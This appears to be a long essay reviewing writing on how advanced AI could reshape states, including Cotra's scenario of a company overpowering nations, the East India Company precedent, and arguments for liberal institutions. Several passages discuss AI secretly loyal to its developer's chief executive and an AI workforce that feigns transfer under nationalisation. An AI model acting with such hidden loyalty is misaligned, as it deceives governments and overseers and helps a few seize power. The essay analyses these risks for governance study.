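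Easier enforcement can also make a law harsher without anyone changing it. In 2022 Tesla recalled software that let its cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as many human drivers do. Police overlook most rolling stops, but a regulator can forbid software from making any. If AI detected every minor offence, people could lose freedoms they have only because officials are busy or lenient. Legislators might respond by repealing outdated laws. A government also cannot punish an AI system as it would an official, and one faulty model could make the same mistake in dozens of agencies.

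The middle level is the agency itself. In some agencies, software already makes most routine decisions and few staff have any discretion. Bullock and colleagues expect more capable AI to extend this arrangement to work that now requires judgement. One system might run an entire agency by copying itself for each task. Control would then pass to very few people unless lawmakers divided it. Replacing most of an army's commanders would similarly leave fewer people able to refuse an order. Alternatively, separate AI agents could take over individual jobs within the existing hierarchy. That would preserve some checks, but only if the agents did not all obey the same person.

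Capable software does not automatically make an agency effective. In a field test that the paper cites, a tax department used a model to find bogus firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the findings, and its follow-up was slow and inconsistent.

AI could change how citizens tell a government what they want. Researchers have experimented with "digital twins", models that predict a person's political preferences and might eventually vote on that person's behalf. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a twin that was right 99% of the time would be a reasonable proxy for someone without the time to study an issue. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but if 1% of all votes wrongly went from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by two percentage points, enough to decide a close election. Whoever trained the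 twins could introduce such a bias on purpose. Citizens who let software vote for them might also stop taking part in politics.

The paper recommends stronger privacy technology, human oversight of AI officials and small local trials of new democratic methods. It does not estimate whether a despotic or an absent state is more likely.

### Governments that fall behind

In the second part of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Hammond argues that the size of a government depends on the cost of monitoring people and making agreements. He cites a study of the United States between 1817 and 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. As railways and telegraph lines spread, politicians could monitor distant officials, and the federal bureaucracy grew.

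AI makes monitoring much cheaper, so on this evidence the state seems likely to grow. Hammond, however, expects liberal governments to weaken, because constitutional rights bar them from the most intrusive monitoring. Employers, landlords and online platforms face fewer restrictions and will probably adopt AI sooner.

The third part, also published by the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a scenario in which the US government barely changes. In the early 2030s, regulators can no longer keep track of the economy, AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit, and people take their disputes to private AI judges because the courts are overwhelmed. After 2040, many cities become company towns with checkpoints and their own security, while the rest of the country is largely lawless. Elsewhere, strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours.

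Hammond sees ride-hailing as an early example. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and the apps' ratings and tracking took over much of the work of public regulation. But the city regained some control in 2018, when it capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles and approved minimum pay for drivers.

The US government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 shows that officials can act fast against a few large companies. It is much weaker evidence that they could tax and regulate millions of AI agents, the task that overwhelms them in Hammond's scenario.

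Hammond acknowledges that small jurisdictions such as private cities are vulnerable to conquest, and that competition between small jurisdictions helped to create the modern nation-state. A company town that made laws, collected taxes and defended its borders would meet Michael Mann's definition of a state. A country that broke up into such towns would have many small states in place of one large one, and residents might have no vote in any of them.

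### A company that the army depends on

Ajeya Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) describes a faster way for a company to displace a government. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, they will increasingly need AI to catch criminals who have AI, and armies will need it to defend against other armies' AI. This dependence is less dangerous while several companies sell similar models, because the government can switch suppliers. But if automated research turned a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in capability, other companies' AI might be too weak to defend anyone against the leader's.

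The leading company could supply the police and army with AI that is secretly loyal to its chief executive, but this plan requires successful deception. It could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military, but it would need factories, materials and enough time to build the weapons before the government noticed.

Cotra considers trying to keep several companies at the same level, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in two other remedies. One would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. The other would require them to train models to obey the law over the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly changing this. Outsiders would have to check that companies obeyed either rule.

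The first remedy would have to apply almost immediately. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, and at ten times today's pace, six weeks would bring more than a year's progress. The remedy would also put powerful hacking tools on sale to anyone, which Anthropic and the US government tried to prevent in 2026. A narrower version could give access only to courts, legislatures and rival developers, but someone would have to choose which ones. The second remedy would avoid that problem but would not settle what the law requires in a constitutional crisis.

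A reader who comments as Linch replied that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely. In this view, the executive branch would control model releases and the goals that companies train into their AI, which would concentrate power there instead. Linch wrote this on 28 June 2026, about two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, and events since then broadly support the prediction that officials will intervene. They do not show what would happen if a company's lead became overwhelming before officials understood it. Somebody would also have to carry out the nationalisation order, and the government's own AI might come from the company it was trying to seize.

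### The English East India Company

The East India Company is a precedent for a company with the powers of a state. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, helped by one of his commanders, who had secretly agreed to betray him. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Lumen Learning's *British India* describes how it became more of an administrator than a trader over the following decades. The company used taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more land for it to tax. According to Cartwright's *The Armies of the East India Company*, it eventually employed more than 250,000 fighting men and had its own navy.

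The Company also had allies in Parliament, where 23% of members in the 1770s worked for it or owned its shares, according to the World History Encyclopedia. If they had all voted against reform, reformers would have needed about 65% of the remaining members for a majority.

Parliament gained control anyway, but slowly. It passed the first major law regulating the Company in 1773, when the Company needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy. In 1784 it gave ministers the power to supervise the Company's political decisions. It ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, an 1858 law transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown. History Hit's *What Brought Down the East India Company?* says this law "effectively nationalised" the Company.

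This history supports Linch's reply, since the British state absorbed a company that had far more armed men than any AI developer has. But a famine that began in Bengal in 1769 may have killed millions of people while the Company was collecting taxes there, and absorbing the Company took 85 years from the first law to the last, whereas a government facing an intelligence explosion might have only months.

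Indian rulers lost their territory or most of their independence to the East India Company, while Britain's government survived and inherited an empire. Countries that depend on foreign AI may therefore have more to fear than the country where a leading developer is based. *The Invisible Charter* (2026) makes this comparison, arguing that AI companies are supplying essential systems to countries that cannot inspect, copy or refuse them, and that this technical dependence will turn into political control.

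Others apply the comparison to the United States. Allison Stanger argues that technology companies are repeating colonisation at a faster pace (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). She compares the East India Company's gradual takeover in India with how quickly DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in 2025, spread through the American government. The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the Company, thinks governments still have the tools to break up such power but lack the nerve to use them, according to Common Dreams.

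A modern AI developer lacks most of what made the Company a state. It has no soldiers or territory, it cannot tax anyone, and no charter protects it from competition. Rivals can match its products within months. Governments can also supervise it much more easily. Letters between London and Calcutta often took about six months each way, so the Company's officials could start a war before their directors heard about it. The US government can send police to an American developer's offices in an afternoon, or cut off the electricity to its data centres.

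The developer may have an advantage if governments depend on its systems. The P2P Foundation Wiki's *Company-State* quotes Indy Johar, who calls this power "infrastructural" because most modern corporations do not govern territory. A company can influence a state it does not rule if the state needs the company's products to function.

Nationalisation was also easier in 1858 because the Company's workforce was human. Its European units transferred to the British Army, although thousands of the soldiers objected and took a discharge, according to the National Army Museum. An AI workforce that was secretly loyal to its developer could appear to transfer while continuing to serve that developer.

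### States and corporations as artificial agents

The political theorist David Runciman thinks AI is arriving in a world that already contains powerful artificial agents, because people have been building modern states and corporations for centuries. Both can make decisions that no individual member intended, and both can keep working after every person in them has been replaced. People can also copy their basic design from one country to another, which Runciman considers the most important difference between modern states and ancient ones such as Rome.

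Runciman uses the term "First Singularity" for the transformation that states and corporations brought about. Over the past two centuries, economic growth accelerated sharply and life expectancy more than doubled, but states and corporations also gave people the means to fight world wars and ruin the environment. A Second Singularity would take place in a world that states and corporations still dominate, and its effect on people would depend on how states, corporations and AI interacted. States and corporations might compete to control AI, or cooperate with it and ignore what people want.

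The East India Company fits this account well. A state created it, it became a state elsewhere, and its creator eventually absorbed it. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of Runciman's book, Blake Smith concludes that states and corporations are the best means of restraining AI, but that both are already using AI in ways that undermine freedom. People would have to repair these older artificial agents in order to control AI.

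Runciman recognises an important limit to the comparison, which is that states and corporations have always depended at least partly on people, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaced these people, a state would become much more like the machine Runciman describes.

### The case for ordinary liberal institutions

In their August 2026 paper *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that most writing on the far future underestimates existing institutions. They define liberalism as a market economy under democratic government, and think it is the best system even for a future with advanced AI and settlements in space. They compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who correctly saw that early industry was pushing down wages and concentrating wealth, but wrongly concluded that only a new system could solve these problems. Liberal countries responded with welfare states, and their economies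 created jobs nobody in his time could have imagined.

The paper examines whether AI would undermine the standard arguments for markets and democracy. One argument for markets is that they reveal what people want. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and people express it only when they choose between real goods at real prices. A superintelligent planner could process more information than any ministry, but it would still have to obtain this knowledge. Under ideal conditions, markets also leave no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off, so even a perfect planner could not improve on them in that sense.

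Real markets fail when one firm has no competitors, when a factory's pollution harms its neighbours, or when deals cost too much to negotiate. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make negotiation cheaper. They think competition will wear down most monopolies and that governments can break up the others, as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911.

One of their arguments for democracy concerns how leaders stay in power. Suppose a leader has $100 billion to spend on supporters. A dictator who needs 1,000 of them can give each $100 million. A president who needs 50 million voters can give each only $2,000. If spending the same money on roads, schools and research would be worth $5,000 to each voter, the president does better by providing these public goods.

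Democracies can also correct their mistakes. Voters can remove a government when they notice that things are going badly, even if they do not know which policy would be best. This ability becomes more valuable when nobody can predict what a new technology will do. The paper concedes that another traditional benefit of democracy, pooling the knowledge of many voters, may matter less once AI can make very accurate predictions.

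Goldstein and Salib doubt that taxes from AI would make a democracy as unaccountable as some oil states, which own the oil and need few people to sell it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners to pay. Even if one company owned all the AI, they argue, it would be politically easy for a democracy to tax or seize it and share the proceeds. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth.

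They are more suspicious of new institutions designed for the far future. The philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would take time, perhaps centuries, to decide what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. An economy growing by 3% a year would be about 370 times as large after 200 years. Preventing radical change for that long would mean preventing ordinary growth, and someone would need the power to enforce the restriction.

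The paper also compares two ways of reaching a good future. A small, well-meaning group that seized power might have a 20% chance of achieving half the value of the best possible future, for an expected value of 10%. If liberal institutions were certain to achieve 45%, they would be the better choice, even though they could never reach half. The numbers are invented, but they show why aiming for an ideal outcome can justify a bad gamble.

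Liberal institutions would still need large changes. For example, if every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing hardware could create enough voters to win any election. Goldstein and Salib suggest constitutional rules that would limit AI's share of the total vote or deny the vote to AI systems that merely serve particular people.

### Premises that an overwhelming lead would remove

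Most of these arguments depend on no single actor being much stronger than everyone else. The table shows how the arguments could change if a ruler or company gained an overwhelming lead in AI and turned it into usable force.

| Argument for liberal institutions | What it assumes | What an overwhelming lead could change |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and law wear down monopolies | Rivals can invent substitutes, and the state can break up a firm | The leader invents everything first and supplies the state's enforcers |
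| Leaders win support by providing public goods | Leaders need many supporters | AI does the supporters' work |
| Elites share power to avoid a revolt | A revolt might succeed | Automated forces defeat it |
| Voters can tax or seize an AI company | Police and soldiers obey the elected government | The company's AI decides whether they do |
| Elections correct mistakes | Losers leave office | The loser can ignore the result |

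The third row comes from Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier work on why elites accept democracy. An elite that fears a revolt could promise to share its wealth, but people would expect it to break the promise once the danger had passed. Giving people the vote makes the promise credible. If the elite would lose everything in a successful revolt but only 30% of its wealth to taxes under democracy, it should accept democracy when the chance of such a revolt is above 30%. If automated police reduced that chance from 40% to 5%, the elite would do better to keep power.

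Goldstein and Salib answer that new weapons might make citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that AI systems with their own goals might demand a share of the wealth. The first answer depends on AI spreading widely, which an overwhelming lead would prevent. The second would not help if the AI obeyed its owner, as an ambitious ruler would want it to.

They also argue that a permanent takeover would require a more dominant institution than any that has existed, and they see no obvious way for one to emerge in a liberal democracy. Elections, divided powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent such an institution from emerging. An intelligence explosion might produce one, because a developer could gain an enormous lead without anyone else's agreement, though it would still have to turn that lead into power. Their argument is strongest if several developers remain close together,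 as they were in late 2026. They accept that politics could be very different if a government owned one dominant AI.

### Carvalho's worst case

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. In his scenario, governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules to compete with China. They finance the companies, limit competition between them and protect their secrets, until the companies merge with the security state into an "AI complex". Cheap capital and light regulation let this complex buy energy suppliers, chip makers and other firms. Businesses that have replaced their staff with the complex's AI cannot leave when it raises prices.

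The more fundamental danger is that the rich and powerful would no longer need other people's work, which could happen even if no small group of companies dominated. Elites have depended on this work throughout history. A feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food, and an industrialist needed healthy, educated workers who did not strike. If AI and robots did all this work, elites would have no material reason to pay for schools, hospitals or a universal basic income. Carvalho argues that cheap AI that anyone could run would reduce the power of the leading developers but would not restore this mutual dependence.

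Carvalho also thinks people's abilities could decline. If an AI system goes from beating half of human programmers to beating 85% of them, fewer students will bother to learn programming. That will leave fewer skilled people to teach or inspire the next generation, so companies will have more reason to use AI. He acknowledges considerable evidence that AI has so far made people more productive in fields such as customer support and software development. He expects the decline to begin only as AI replaces human thinking.

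Carvalho reads the Industrial Revolution differently from Goldstein and Salib. Marx was wrong about where capitalism would lead, but most British men still could not vote when he published *Capital* in 1867. Carvalho argues that elites accepted democracy and welfare largely because they feared revolution and needed workers. AI could remove both reasons, so if Carvalho is right, the success of liberal institutions in that period is less reassuring. Goldstein and Salib could answer that established democracies no longer need elites' permission to tax them, though this holds only as long as the government's orders are obeyed.

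Governments could resist parts of Carvalho's scenario more easily than he suggests. He imagines rich families using robots to make everything they need on their own land, which would leave no sales or wages to tax. Even these families would probably have to trade for some minerals, chips and medicines, and a government can tax land whether or not its owner sells anything. The East India Company taxed land this way long before modern income taxes existed. But a government could collect such a tax only if it still had enough force to make the families pay.

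Carvalho's remedies are meant to work before that control is lost. He wants competition authorities to consider how much of the economy a person controls, as well as prices. For example, someone who owned 51% of a company that owned 51% of ten others, each of which owned 51% of ten more, could control firms worth $300 billion while being entitled to only about 30% of their profits. He also wants other democracies to develop their own AI so they don't depend on the United States.

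Carvalho's most unusual proposal is to choose some legislators by lottery, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials. These legislators would have no election campaigns for companies to fund, and most would have no ties to the AI industry. They would probably know less than professional politicians, and lobbyists could still try to influence them once selected. Carvalho accepts some loss of expertise because he expects AI to make up for it, but if that AI came from the companies the legislators were supposed to restrain, they would also need independent advice.
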